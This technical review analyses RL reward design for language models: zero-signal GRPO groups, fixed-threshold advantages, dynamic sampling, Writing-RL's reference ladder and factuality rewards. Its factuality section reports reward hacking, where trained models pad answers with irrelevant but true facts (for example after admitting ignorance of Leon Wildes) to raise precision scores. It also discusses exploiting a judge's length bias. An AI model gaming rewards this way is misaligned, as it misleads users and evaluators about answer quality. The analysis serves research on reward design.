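These figures assume that every prompt is equally hard. If half the prompts have a success rate of 5 per cent and half have 45 per cent, the average is still 25 per cent, but 81 per cent of groups in the first half and 13 per cent in the second have zero signal, or 47 per cent overall. In the extreme case, the policy always solves a quarter of the prompts and never solves the rest, and no group carries any signal. For a given average success rate, uneven difficulty can only raise the share of zero-signal groups,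 because $D$ is a convex function of $p$: its second derivative, $G(G-1)\,[p^{G-2} + (1-p)^{G-2}]$, is never negative.

In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K word problems. For groups of two, the average success rate of 32.5 per cent implies a zero-signal rate of 56 per cent, but they report 90 per cent, which may be too high. They put 57.5 per cent of prompts at a success rate of 0 and 22.5 per cent at 1, which leaves 20 per cent with an average of one half. One would expect this pattern if each rate came from a single pair of answers. In that case, 80 per cent of the pairs agreed, and the formula added the other 10 points.

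Their more direct evidence is a count from one logged training run with groups of four. Of 800 groups, 69 per cent had no signal because all four responses scored the same. All four were wrong in about 55 per cent of the 800 groups and right in 14.5 per cent.

### The group mean against a fixed threshold

Nie and colleagues trained the model for 200 steps with different formulas for the advantage. One subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. They call it DrGRPO, although the Dr. GRPO of Liu and colleagues leaves out the division. Another, which they call Sign, uses a fixed threshold:

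$$A = 2r - 1$$

A right answer gets an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1, regardless of the rest of the group, so when every answer is wrong, training makes all of them less likely. A third formula, TASA, also gives answers a nonzero advantage when the whole group scores the same, but only +1/4 or −1/4 each in groups of four.

| Advantage | GSM8K accuracy, groups of four | GSM8K accuracy, groups of eight |
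|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Group mean, divided by standard deviation | 28.4% | 81.7% |
| TASA | 45.9% | not tested |
| Fixed threshold | 73.8% | 85.8% |

Each figure for a trained model is an average of seven runs, except for the fixed threshold in groups of eight, which is an average of five. In groups of four, the gap between the fixed threshold and the group mean is far larger than the variation between runs. The worst fixed-threshold run there reached 64.6 per cent, and the best group-mean run reached 30.6 per cent.

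Nie and colleagues blame the zero-signal groups, in which every response scores the same and the group mean therefore gives no update. They prove that under the fixed threshold, all-wrong groups contribute $(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla p$ to the average update, where $p$ is the chance that a single answer is right. This contribution raises the chance that at least one of $G$ answers is right. In a run with the threshold, the share of all-wrong groups fell from 70 to 10 per cent. With the group mean, the share of zero-signal groups stayed near 70 per cent.

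### What a constant baseline can change

The threshold formula is the same as $2\,(r - \tfrac12)$, an ordinary policy gradient with a constant baseline of one half and a doubled step. By the algebra of baselines, its average update on a prompt is $2\nabla p$. For the group mean with division, the calculation that Nie and colleagues set out for groups of four simplifies to

$$\big[1.5 - 0.40\,p(1-p)\big]\,\nabla p$$

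The bracket is 1.42 at $p = 0.25$ and lies between 1.40 and 1.50 for every $p$, so both methods push in the same direction on average and weight easy and hard prompts almost identically. Under the group mean, groups whose responses all score the same contribute nothing, but mixed groups largely make up for this with larger advantages. For example, a single right answer among four gets an advantage of +1.5 instead of +1.

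The gap must therefore come from something the average update leaves out. Step size is an unlikely cause, since a factor of 1.4 is equivalent to about 80 extra steps. TASA's average update at $p = 0.25$ is also $1.02\,\nabla p$, which is smaller than the group mean's, yet TASA learned more. Nie and colleagues conclude that the difference depends on whether a method gets any signal from zero-signal groups, and the TASA result is their best evidence. But that result doesn't explain why the signal would matter beyond its contribution to the average.

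The fixed threshold isn't obviously less noisy than the group mean either. A rough measure of noise is the average squared advantage divided by the square of the multiplier on $\nabla p$. For the threshold this is always 0.25. For the group mean it is also 0.25 on a prompt with a success rate of 25 per cent, but only 0.06 at 5 per cent, so the threshold is about four times noisier on prompts that the policy rarely solves.

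A baseline can also affect which policy a run reaches over many steps. At a success rate of 25 per cent, three quarters of the threshold's advantages are negative, so training mainly lowers the probability of what the policy currently writes. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows the effect of the baseline in a simulated maze with three goals worth 1, 0.6 and 0.3. Every plotted run found the best goal with a baseline of +1, which makes most advantages negative, but some runs moved towards the worst goal with a baseline of −1. The fixed threshold may have helped in the same way by keeping the policy from settling too early, though Nie and colleagues didn't test other constants.

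Their training also included clipping and a KL term, which their theory leaves out. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that when the answers come from an older policy, clipping makes the baseline change the update itself. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) likewise finds that the baseline cannot be chosen arbitrarily in that setting.

### Why the untrained model scores so low

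A score of 25.5 per cent is surprisingly low for this model, because GSM8K contains grade-school problems. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, tested it on the same 1,319 problems with a 512-token limit. It solved 93.2 per cent when it answered directly, but only 15.5 per cent in thinking mode, where it writes out a chain of reasoning first. Most of those chains reached the limit before the model gave an answer. Doubling the limit raised the thinking score to 41.8 per cent.

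In an appendix to *Gradient Starvation*, the fixed-threshold model again beat the group-mean model, but by 8 points instead of 45. On 200 of the test problems, with sampled answers of up to 512 tokens, the untrained model scored 81.4 per cent, the group-mean model 85.3 and the fixed-threshold model 93.2.

The main test instead used the model's most probable answer and read the result after a marker of four hash signs. Nie and colleagues give no token limit for this test, but they cut answers off at 256 tokens in training. The two tests differ in too many ways to tell whether the limit or the marker caused the untrained model's lower score on the main test. Poor arithmetic can't explain it, because the same model solves four fifths of the problems under the other test. Much of the difference between 28.4 and 73.8 per cent therefore probably comes from how soon the policy learned to finish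 in time and present its answer as the checker expects.

A skill like that helps on every prompt. As the policy begins to solve a prompt, that prompt also yields more mixed groups, so a small early lead can grow quickly under the group mean. Training was also short, with the logged run using four groups per step, or 800 in total, for a training set of 7,473 problems. If zero-signal groups occur independently, 23 per cent of the group-mean updates contained no mixed group. Nie and colleagues say they can't rule out that longer training would close part of the gap.

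They read the recovery in groups of eight as support for their explanation, since larger groups are less often unanimous. But those runs also had a limit of 192 tokens and twice as much gradient accumulation, which probably means 64 answers per update instead of 16. By the same calculation as before, the group mean's average update at $p = 0.25$ grows by only a third, from 1.42 to $1.90\,\nabla p$, so group size alone may not explain the 53-point rise in accuracy.

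The fixed threshold's advantage also did not carry over to MATH-500. After training in groups of eight, the group-mean models averaged 32.3 per cent on that benchmark and the fixed-threshold models averaged 29.3 per cent, with three runs each.

Elsewhere, adding a signal to zero-signal groups has achieved little. RL-ZVP gives each token in these groups an advantage that depends on how uncertain the model was about it. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added RL-ZVP to GRPO for two small Qwen3.5 models and gained 0.1 to 0.3 points. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on zero-signal groups. RL-ZVP lowered the model's average score from 62.3 to 61.3, though a method designed to favour tokens that contribute to correct reasoning scored 3.2 points higher than RL-ZVP. Both experiments suggest that these groups hold much less information than the GSM8K result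 implies, although neither tests a plain threshold.

### Sampling until the group is mixed

A trainer can also discard groups whose responses all score the same and sample new prompts until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced this as dynamic sampling. Its rewards are +1 and −1, like the advantages in Nie and colleagues' threshold method, but DAPO then subtracts the group mean, so responses that all score the same still get zero advantage. Dynamic sampling was the last in a series of changes to GRPO tested on a 32-billion-parameter model, and adding it raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50.

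Nie and colleagues leave a comparison with DAPO to future work. That comparison would be the most useful one, because DAPO's resampling removes the groups that give no signal without changing the baseline. If resampling closed the gap, lack of signal would be the likely cause; otherwise, the threshold must have some other effect.

Resampling takes extra computation. At a zero-signal rate of 69 per cent, filling a batch takes $1/(1-0.69)$, or about 3.2, times as many samples. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), on a Chinese model for school mathematics, reports that dynamic sampling needed up to three to nine times as many. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling added over 25 per cent to each step's computing time, and the run without it did better after accuracy peaked around step 75.

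Plain GRPO gets no signal from the groups that dynamic sampling discards. Dynamic sampling replaces them with more groups with mixed scores, drawn from the same pool of prompts, so the balance between hard and easy prompts that GRPO learns from stays the same. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) nevertheless objects that dynamic sampling narrows training to a middle band by discarding the hardest and easiest prompts. Its alternative, adaptive sampling, can change the balance because it gives some prompts more attempts than others.

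Other methods make mixed groups more common. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the randomness of sampling based on a prompt's history, so that prompts that have stopped giving a signal can give one again. *Prompt replay* (2026) stores prompts that gave a strong signal and reuses them later. This greatly reduced the number of zero-signal groups and raised accuracy faster, but the ordinary run eventually caught up, so in that experiment zero-signal groups slowed training without lowering final accuracy.

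### Prompts the policy has mastered

When every response in a group is correct, the policy has little left to learn from that prompt, unless a length penalty gives the responses different scores. With the group mean as the baseline, training on the prompt stops automatically and resumes if the policy makes a mistake, so nobody has to set a threshold or remove the prompt from the training set.

The fixed threshold keeps giving every right answer an advantage of +1. Once the success rate $p$ reaches 1, the updates average to zero because $\nabla p$ is zero. Each single update still makes the sampled answers more likely and other answers less likely, including equally good ones. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that a policy loses variety mainly because of tokens with positive advantages, and the threshold gives every token a positive advantage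 when all the answers are right.

Nie and colleagues' results show no such harm. When they drew up to 100 answers per problem, the fixed-threshold model solved 99.4 per cent of problems at least once, compared with 99.0 per cent for the group-mean model and 97.2 per cent for the untrained model. But almost any policy finds a correct answer to a GSM8K problem in 100 attempts, so the test was very unlikely to detect a loss of variety.

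An intermediate option is to add a small constant $\delta$ to the group mean. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, every answer in an all-right or all-wrong group then gets an advantage of $-\delta$. At the recommended value of 0.01, this only slightly discourages what the policy already does, and it never reinforces a mastered answer.

### Rewards near their ceiling

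With several rewards, subtracting the group mean doesn't always remove the signal from a reward the policy has nearly mastered. For example, a policy may follow the required format in nearly every answer while still getting most problems wrong. If the trainer standardises each reward separately within the group, dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare format mistake a large negative advantage.

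Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce the weight of a reward as it approaches its maximum. They measure its saturation $s$ as the batch's average reward on a scale from the lowest possible value to the highest, and multiply its weight by

$$(1-s)^{\gamma}$$

If format is at 0.95 and correctness is at 0.40, then with $\gamma = 1$ the factors are 0.05 for format and 0.60 for correctness, so correctness counts twelve times as much relative to format as it did before.

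They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to be both correct and brief. Plain GRPO on the combined reward lowered average accuracy over four mathematics tests from 47.8 to 33.2 per cent. Standardising the rewards separately gave 42.6 per cent, and adding the saturation weights with $\gamma = 0.75$ gave 49.9 per cent. Some of that accuracy came from longer answers, which averaged 856 tokens with the weights, 487 without them and 2,212 before training. In a separate set of 15 comparisons, the weights improved accuracy in 12 but made answers exceed the length budget more often in 10.

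The method can overestimate how much a reward can still improve. If some of the reference answers are wrong, correctness can never reach 1, but training continues as if it could. The weights also don't create a training signal when every response in a group scores the same. With a single reward, the advantages are proportional to GRPO's, so they are still zero for such a group.

### Ranking answers that score the same

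Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, break the ties instead. In their GRPO training, the share of groups with mixed outcomes fell below 40 per cent in the later stages. They rank the answers in each group and add a small bonus to the right-or-wrong reward:

$$s_i = r_i + 0.1\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{r_{\max}}{\text{rank}_i} - 1\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 or 0 and $r_{\max}$ is the lowest rank. In a group of eight, the best answer gains 0.1, the fourth gains 0.076 and the last gains nothing. Right answers always rank above wrong ones. Among right answers, shorter ones rank higher, with length compared in steps of 2,048 tokens, and a separately trained ranking model orders those of similar length.

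When every answer in a group is right, subtracting the group mean would give the lower-ranked half negative advantages. Niu and colleagues therefore don't let a right answer's advantage fall below −0.001 or a wrong answer's rise above +0.001. The advantages then sum to more than zero in an all-right group and less than zero in an all-wrong group, much as they do under the fixed threshold, but which answers are pushed up or down depends on their ranking.

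For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the ranking method raised the average score over eight mathematics tests to 55.4, compared with 53.4 for GRPO and 54.0 for DAPO, and produced shorter answers than either. On two kinds of logic puzzle, it averaged 24.8, compared with 12.5 for GRPO and 17.6 for DAPO. When the training data was as easy as GSM8K, where all responses in a group often score the same, GRPO improved the model only slightly, while the ranking method still helped.

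The comparison isn't quite even, because the ranking model is a 7-billion-parameter network that GRPO and DAPO did without. Besides making it possible to learn from groups with identical scores, it adds new information about which answers are better. Niu and colleagues partly separated these two effects in a writing experiment. Training on a public reward model's scores gave 72.9 points on a writing test, and converting the same scores to ranks gave 73.6. Their own ranking model gave 81.3, so most of the gain on that task came from using a different model to evaluate the answers, and little came from ranking itself.

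## A fixed reference answer that is too weak or too strong: Writing-RL

When a program checks the answers, a trainer can drop a problem that the policy always or never solves, but can't make it easier. If a judge instead compares the policy's answer with a reference answer, the trainer can switch to a weaker reference when the policy loses every comparison, or to a stronger one when it wins every comparison.

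*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice for long-form writing of up to 10,000 tokens. The training started from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B after both had been fine-tuned on writing examples. For each prompt, the policy writes a text, and a larger model, Qwen-Plus, compares it with a reference answer. The reward is 1 if the judge prefers the policy's text, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the reference. Most of the experiments use PPO, so the baseline comes from a critic rather than from other responses to the same prompt.

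### How much a win or a loss can teach

Ignoring ties, the reward is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses this variance to measure how much a policy can learn from a mathematics problem. Lei and colleagues cite that paper to support keeping comparisons neither too easy nor too hard.

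When the contrast between winning and losing texts is held equal, the update is proportional to this variance. The same is true for right-or-wrong answers if the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the judge follows the S-shaped curve of the toy problem, $p(1-p)$ is also the slope of that curve, so it measures how much the win probability rises for a small gain in quality.

| Win probability | Variance | Share of the maximum | Rarer outcomes expected in 32 comparisons |
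|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 | 8% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.0900 | 36% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 0.1875 | 75% | 8 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 100% | 16 |
| 75% | 0.1875 | 75% | 8 |
| 90% | 0.0900 | 36% | 3.2 |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 8% | 0.6 |

Lei and colleagues train on batches of 32. At a win probability of 2 or 98 per cent, about half of these batches would contain only losses or only wins. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would soften the drop, leaving 28 per cent of the maximum instead of 8 per cent, but only in groups that contain both outcomes.

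The table is symmetric, but where a policy starts in it depends on the reference. A policy compared with its own earlier answers starts near even odds, where the signal is strongest, and the signal fades only after the policy has improved. If the reference is far better, the policy starts at the top of the table and has to find its first improvements with almost no signal. We would therefore expect a weak reference to limit the gains from training and a strong one to prevent them.

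### Four references on one benchmark

Lei and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 model against four sets of references and tested the resulting models on WritingBench, which has over 1,200 writing tasks graded by a model fine-tuned for the purpose. "Best available" means that the reference for each prompt is the highest-graded answer from all the candidate models. The scores are from the published version, Lei, Li and colleagues (2026).

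| Reference answers | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| The starting model's own | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Best available | 82.51 |

According to Lei and colleagues, weak references such as the model's own answers saturate quickly. The policy reaches a near-perfect win rate and stops improving, since every policy that always beats the reference earns the same reward. This may well have happened, but it reduced the gain very little. The run with self-generated references gained 94 per cent as much as the run with Qwen-Plus references. Their scores differ by 0.18 points, which is less than the reported spread of 0.23 in the Qwen-Plus score. That spread comes from three evaluations of the trained model, so it doesn't include the variation between training runs, which could be larger.

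The self-generated references also did better than no reference. When the judge graded each text on its own, training reached only 84.50. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model trained with a similar comparison, gives one possible reason. The model's developers found that when responses were scored separately, the scores within each group covered only about a quarter of the reward range.

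Training against the best available references clearly harmed the model, which ended 1.2 points below where it started. Lei and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards early in training, which made the optimisation unstable. Sparse rewards alone would explain why the model didn't improve, but not why it got worse.

Errors by the judge could explain the rest. Suppose the judge gets one comparison in ten wrong, whichever text is better. If the policy's text is really better half the time, 10 per cent of its recorded wins are errors. If it is better only 2 per cent of the time, 84 per cent of its recorded wins are errors, and training mostly reinforces whatever misled the judge. The KL penalty, with a coefficient of only 0.001, would do little to stop the policy from drifting. If the policy's text is better 98 per cent of the time, 84 per cent of its recorded losses are errors, so a saturated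 run can drift too, but by then the policy has already improved.

### How strong the references were

The model names in the table don't reliably show how hard each reference was to beat. Qwen-Plus scores 77.62 on WritingBench, six points below the untrained policy, and GPT-4o scores 83.42, about the same as the policy. By this measure, the self-generated references may have been stronger than those from Qwen-Plus. But Qwen-Plus was also the judge, and Lei and colleagues note that judges tend to favour their own writing. This could have made its answers harder to beat than you would expect from its score.

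The choice of prompts also affected the difficulty. Before training, Lei and colleagues graded the policy's answer and other models' answers to each prompt, and kept the prompts on which the best answer outscored the policy's by the most.

| Prompts | Starting policy's average grade | Gap to the best answer | Score after training against Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 84.20 | 3.64 | 85.91 |
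| 1,500 hardest | 77.61 | 8.18 | 86.29 |
| 1,500 with the largest gap | 78.84 | 9.16 | 86.98 |

The best reference answers average about 88 in both the full set and the set with the largest gap, so the selection hardly changed their quality. It mainly picked prompts on which the policy was weak, which made the gap two and a half times as large.

Selecting these prompts helped when the reference came from Qwen-Plus, but it probably also made the best available references nearly impossible to beat. Lei and colleagues appear to have compared the four references on the selected prompts, since the Qwen-Plus run has the same score in both experiments. On ordinary prompts, where the best answer was only 3.64 points ahead, using it as the reference might have done less harm or none, but they did not test this.

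Instead of weakening the reference, a trainer can improve the policy before reinforcement learning. Beam's developers did this with several rounds of supervised training. In their in-house ranking, the model's implied win rate against a fixed comparison model rose from about 24 to 37 per cent, which raised $p(1-p)$ from 0.18 to 0.23. They report that the starting checkpoint determined both where reinforcement learning began and how fast it progressed.

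The order in which Writing-RL presents the two texts also makes every reference somewhat stronger. Judges tend to prefer whichever text they read first, and Lei and colleagues always put the policy's text second, to add pressure and avoid running a second comparison in the opposite order. If this handicap lowers the log-odds of winning by 0.5, a policy that would otherwise win 90 per cent of the time wins 85 per cent, and the variance rises by 45 per cent. A policy that would otherwise win 10 per cent of the time wins only 6 per cent, and the variance falls by a third. The handicap therefore delays saturation against a weak reference but makes a reference that is already too strong even harder to learn from.

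### A ladder of references

To avoid having to pick one reference, Lei and colleagues give each prompt a ladder of them. It holds the starting policy's own answer and the answers of Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, sorted from lowest to highest grade. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and have the policy write a text for each.
2. Compare each text with the prompt's current reference, which at the start of training is the lowest on the ladder.
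3. Update the policy with the rewards.
4. For every prompt on which the policy won, move up to the next reference, unless the current one is already the highest.

If the policy's response ties with or loses to the reference, the reference stays the same. Each prompt's reference advances separately, so easy prompts reach strong references early, while hard prompts still have weak ones. Each update replaces only one prompt's reference answer, unlike methods that replace a whole reference model.

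If the policy beats the reference with probability $p$, the prompt stays on that rung for $1/p$ visits on average, which is two visits at even odds and 50 at 2 per cent. The ladder therefore moves quickly past references that have become too easy. But a prompt gets stuck when its reference is far too strong for the policy, because the algorithm never moves down. Moving down after a loss would keep each prompt near even odds, where the signal is strongest.

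The ladder's top rung is the same best available answer that lowered the score to 82.51 when it was the reference from the start. The policy should be stronger by the time a prompt reaches that rung. The run may also have been too short for most prompts to get there. About 400 steps with 32 prompts each make 12,800 comparisons. Lei and colleagues describe the training data as 1,500 prompts from each of two collections, which gives about four visits per prompt. (Elsewhere they list the main model under 1,500 prompts, which would give eight or nine.) A prompt reaches the fifth rung after the policy wins on it four times, which takes eight visits on average at even odds. Some of the ladder's benefit may therefore come from not comparing the policy with the best answer on most prompts for most of the run.

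### One win from a noisy judge

Promotion after a single win depends heavily on luck, because the judge makes mistakes and the policy's texts vary in quality. A policy that wins 20 per cent of its comparisons with a reference has a 59 per cent chance of winning at least once in four visits. If promotion required three wins out of four, that policy's chance of promotion would fall to 3 per cent, while a policy that wins 80 per cent of its comparisons would still have an 82 per cent chance. But a prompt that came up only four times in the whole run would then spend all its visits on one rung.

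Lei and colleagues found that Qwen-Plus's verdict matched the majority of five human annotators on 75 per cent of 300 pairs of texts. As a rough worst case, suppose that the other 25 per cent are all errors and that the policy's texts are always worse than the reference. Over four visits, the judge would still have a 68 per cent chance of promoting the prompt at least once and a 26 per cent chance of promoting it at least twice. The real risk should be lower, since some disagreements involve ties and the second position makes a false win less likely.

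Putting the policy's text second may be a better choice than it first appears, because it shifts the judge's errors towards losses. The ladder can recover from a wrongly recorded loss, which only delays promotion until a later visit, but a wrongly recorded win is permanent.

The references may also be ranked in the wrong order. A model fine-tuned for grading ranks them by scoring each one separately, but Qwen-Plus judges the comparisons during training. If Qwen-Plus is biased towards its own writing, the reference it wrote could be harder to beat than one ranked higher. Lei and colleagues trained another model with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. It averaged 84.30 over three writing benchmarks, compared with 84.49 for the model trained with Qwen-Plus as the judge, so any such bias doesn't seem to have mattered much.

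Two later methods depend less on a single verdict. *RRC* (2026) compares each response with several reference answers and rewards it in proportion to the number it beats. If the policy almost always beats one reference and almost never beats another, a third of intermediate strength can still provide a signal. The judge can also repeat each comparison and take a majority vote. If each vote had an independent 25 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three would be wrong about 16 per cent of the time. Voting doesn't remove a bias that affects every vote, such as a preference for long texts.

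*RankBuffer* (2026) ranks earlier responses to each prompt by quality and places each new response on this scale. A lucky win affects one response's reward but doesn't make the comparison harder for later responses. The scale also extends as the policy improves, whereas Lei and colleagues' ladder ends at the fifth reference.

### What the ladder added

Lei and colleagues compared the ladder, which they call a dynamic curriculum, with two simpler schemes. One mixes references of different quality throughout training. The other, the static curriculum, splits the training data into two parts whose references differ in quality. The average covers WritingBench, LongBench-Write (which asks for very long texts) and a creative-writing test.

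| Test | Before training | No curriculum | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 83.71 | 86.51 | 86.40 | 87.23 |
| Creative writing | 70.24 | 71.47 | 72.84 | 73.19 |
| LongBench-Write | 92.56 | 92.26 | 92.26 | 93.06 |
| Average of the three | 82.17 | 83.41 | 83.83 | 84.49 |
| Spread of the average | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

The ladder beats training without a curriculum by 1.08 points, which is fairly large compared with these spreads. It beats the static curriculum by 0.66 points, only slightly more than the static result's spread of 0.54. Because the spreads again come from repeated evaluations, a second training run of each kind could reverse the order of the two curricula.

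The table doesn't include a run with a well-chosen single reference. On WritingBench, the run with only Qwen-Plus references scored 86.98, better than both simpler schemes and 0.25 points below the ladder. That run used only WritingBench's own training prompts, which may have helped it on this test. Training with the ladder on 1,200 selected prompts instead of 1,500 raised the score by a similar amount, to 87.54. The ladder's main benefit may be that a trainer doesn't have to find a suitable reference by trial and error and risk making the model worse with the wrong one.

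### Whether the texts got longer

Some of these gains could have come from the judge favouring long texts. Lei and colleagues instruct Qwen-Plus not to let length influence its verdict and to count a text with severe repetition as the loser. They don't report whether it followed the length instruction, how often the longer text won, or how long the policy's texts were before and after training.

The paper gives output lengths only for LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test about long documents. The Llama model's average output grew 13 per cent, from 790 to 895, and its score rose from 28.4 to 32.8. Lei and colleagues interpret the extra length as more effective reasoning. But the length of multiple-choice answers is weak evidence of the length of essays and stories. The quality score they use for LongBench-Write doesn't help either, because the grader is instructed to ignore whether a text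 meets the requested length.

On 100 writing prompts, human readers preferred the two trained models to their fine-tuned predecessors by margins of 20 and 26 percentage points. The gains are therefore unlikely to come only from the automatic judges' biases, but people can also favour longer texts.

The question matters more with a ladder than with one weak reference. In the toy problem, extra tokens added almost no reward once the policy's text was far longer than the reference. This saturation limits how much a policy can gain from padding, but a ladder removes the limit whenever a stronger reference is also longer. If the new reference matches the policy's text in length, extra tokens add as much reward as they did at the start.

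*Echo-N1* (2025), a paper on models for empathetic conversation, argues that a good reference makes it harder for a policy to succeed through superficial features such as extreme length. In its experiments, rewarding the probability of beating a fixed reference delayed a problem seen with raw scores, but the problem still emerged after about 4,000 samples. Beam's judge compares each answer with a reference on nine attributes, but it still preferred longer answers, so the developers subtracted a length penalty from the reward.

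The records of Writing-RL's training comparisons could largely show whether length bias caused the gains. If the longer text won about as often as the shorter one when human readers considered the two equally good, length bias would be an unlikely cause. Plotting the average length of the policy's texts separately for each rung would show whether promotion to a new reference made the texts longer again.

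## The original model as a guardrail: training for factual answers

In Writing-RL, the comparison with a reference answer was the whole reward. It can also be a small part of the reward, added so that training for something else doesn't make the answers worse. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make fewer false statements in long answers. They gave each answer a small bonus if a judge preferred it to one from the original model (the model before this training).

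### Three terms and how to cheat them

Chen and colleagues check facts with VeriScore, a program that uses language models to split an answer into checkable claims and to look for support for each claim in web search results. If VeriScore finds $T$ claims and support for $F$ of them, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the judge prefers the answer to the original model's}]$$

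where the last factor is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead. The experiments set $\lambda$ to 0, 0.01 or 0.1, and $\mu$ to 0.1 whenever they use the comparison.

The first term is close to precision, the share of claims that have support. A policy can raise its precision by saying less, because one safe fact is easier to get right than fifty. The 1 in the denominator partly offsets this, since one true claim scores 0.5 and ten true claims score 0.91. It also gives an honest "I don't know" a score of 0, because that answer contains no claims.

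The second term rewards detail, measured as the number of supported claims. But a policy that answered every question with the same accurate encyclopedia article would score well on both terms.

The third term is meant to catch irrelevant answers. The original model is given the question and the policy's answer, writes its own answer and picks the better one. Its instructions are to ignore length and not to check facts, so on this term alone a fluent but made-up answer could beat a short, honest one. The reference is also not completely fixed. The original model's parameters never change, but it writes its answer after processing the policy's and could draw on it.

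### Why irrelevant facts pay

In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It then gave a long list of correct facts about the subject.

If the sentence about Wildes contains one true claim and the list contains twenty, adding the list raises the first term from 1/2 to 21/22, a gain of 0.45. Losing the comparison lowers the reward by only 0.1, so the padding raises the total reward even with the comparison and no reward for detail.

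More generally, if a further claim has probability $q$ of finding support, it raises the expected first term whenever

$$\frac{F+q}{T+2} > \frac{F}{T+1}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

Adding a claim raises an answer's score, on average, if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the current score. General facts about a profession or a country are nearly always supported, so adding them lowers the proportion of errors in the answer.

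Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* when they retrained the model without the comparison term. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, their model apologised for having no information about him, explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The first term gave this answer 0.93, but would have given it about 0 without the padding. Their training run was only about a tenth as long as the original, and models trained by other methods padded their biographies about as often, so the reward may not have caused the habit, though it would have reinforced it.

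### The ablations

Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on its own most accurate answers, then trained it with different versions of the reward. GPT-4o, a stronger judge than the one they used in training, compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. The table gives averages over six sets of factual questions.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
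|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, comparison | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, but some of those claims had little to do with the question, and the win rate fell to 43.5 per cent.

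Adding the detail term lowered the win rate to 36.9 per cent, and Chen and colleagues found that general statements of little relevance became more common in the answers. They call it counterintuitive that precision rose as well. The inequality above explains this, since safe facts raise precision too. The increase from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the detail term, while precision rose by 0.048. The detail term may only have pushed the policy slightly towards padding that the precision term already rewarded.

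Training on both precision and the comparison gave a win rate of 54.4 per cent. Precision was 23.1 points higher than the original model's, and the answers contained 23 per cent more supported claims. Training on precision alone had raised precision and the number of supported claims slightly more, so these gains didn't come from the comparison. Adding the comparison lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 10.9 points.

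Training with Direct Preference Optimization on pairs of answers chosen for their difference in precision had a similar result. Precision reached 67.8 per cent, but without a term for overall quality, the win rate was only 37.8 per cent.

The 54.4 per cent win rate is better evidence that the answers didn't get worse than that they improved. On four of the six question sets, the win rate was within three points of 50. Most of the excess over 50 came from LongFact, whose questions call for several paragraphs (65.2 per cent), and from biographies (59.8 per cent).

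Amatya and colleagues also trained a model with the comparison term and found no measurable benefit. Long-answer scores with and without it differed by less than two points. However, their short training changed precision by less than three points, so the comparison had little damage to prevent.

### What ten more true claims are worth

The comparison adds 0.1 to the reward for a win of any size, so improving an answer that already wins doesn't increase this term. The detail term has no upper limit, though each further claim adds less than the one before. The table shows how much ten more true claims add to the reward of an answer with two thirds of its claims supported. It uses natural logarithms, the default in most software.

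| Supported claims before | Added by the detail term, λ = 0.1 | Added by the precision term | Total | Price of losing the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.144 | 0.209 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 0.028 | 0.062 | 0.090 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.1 |

When an answer has 10 supported claims, adding ten irrelevant facts raises the detail term enough to offset about two thirds of the reward lost by losing the comparison with the original model. At 100 supported claims, it offsets about a tenth. With the precision term included, adding ten irrelevant facts to a short answer gains twice as much reward as losing the comparison takes away. The guardrail is therefore weakest on questions like the one about Leon Wildes, where the model can supply few relevant facts and gains the most reward by changing the subject.

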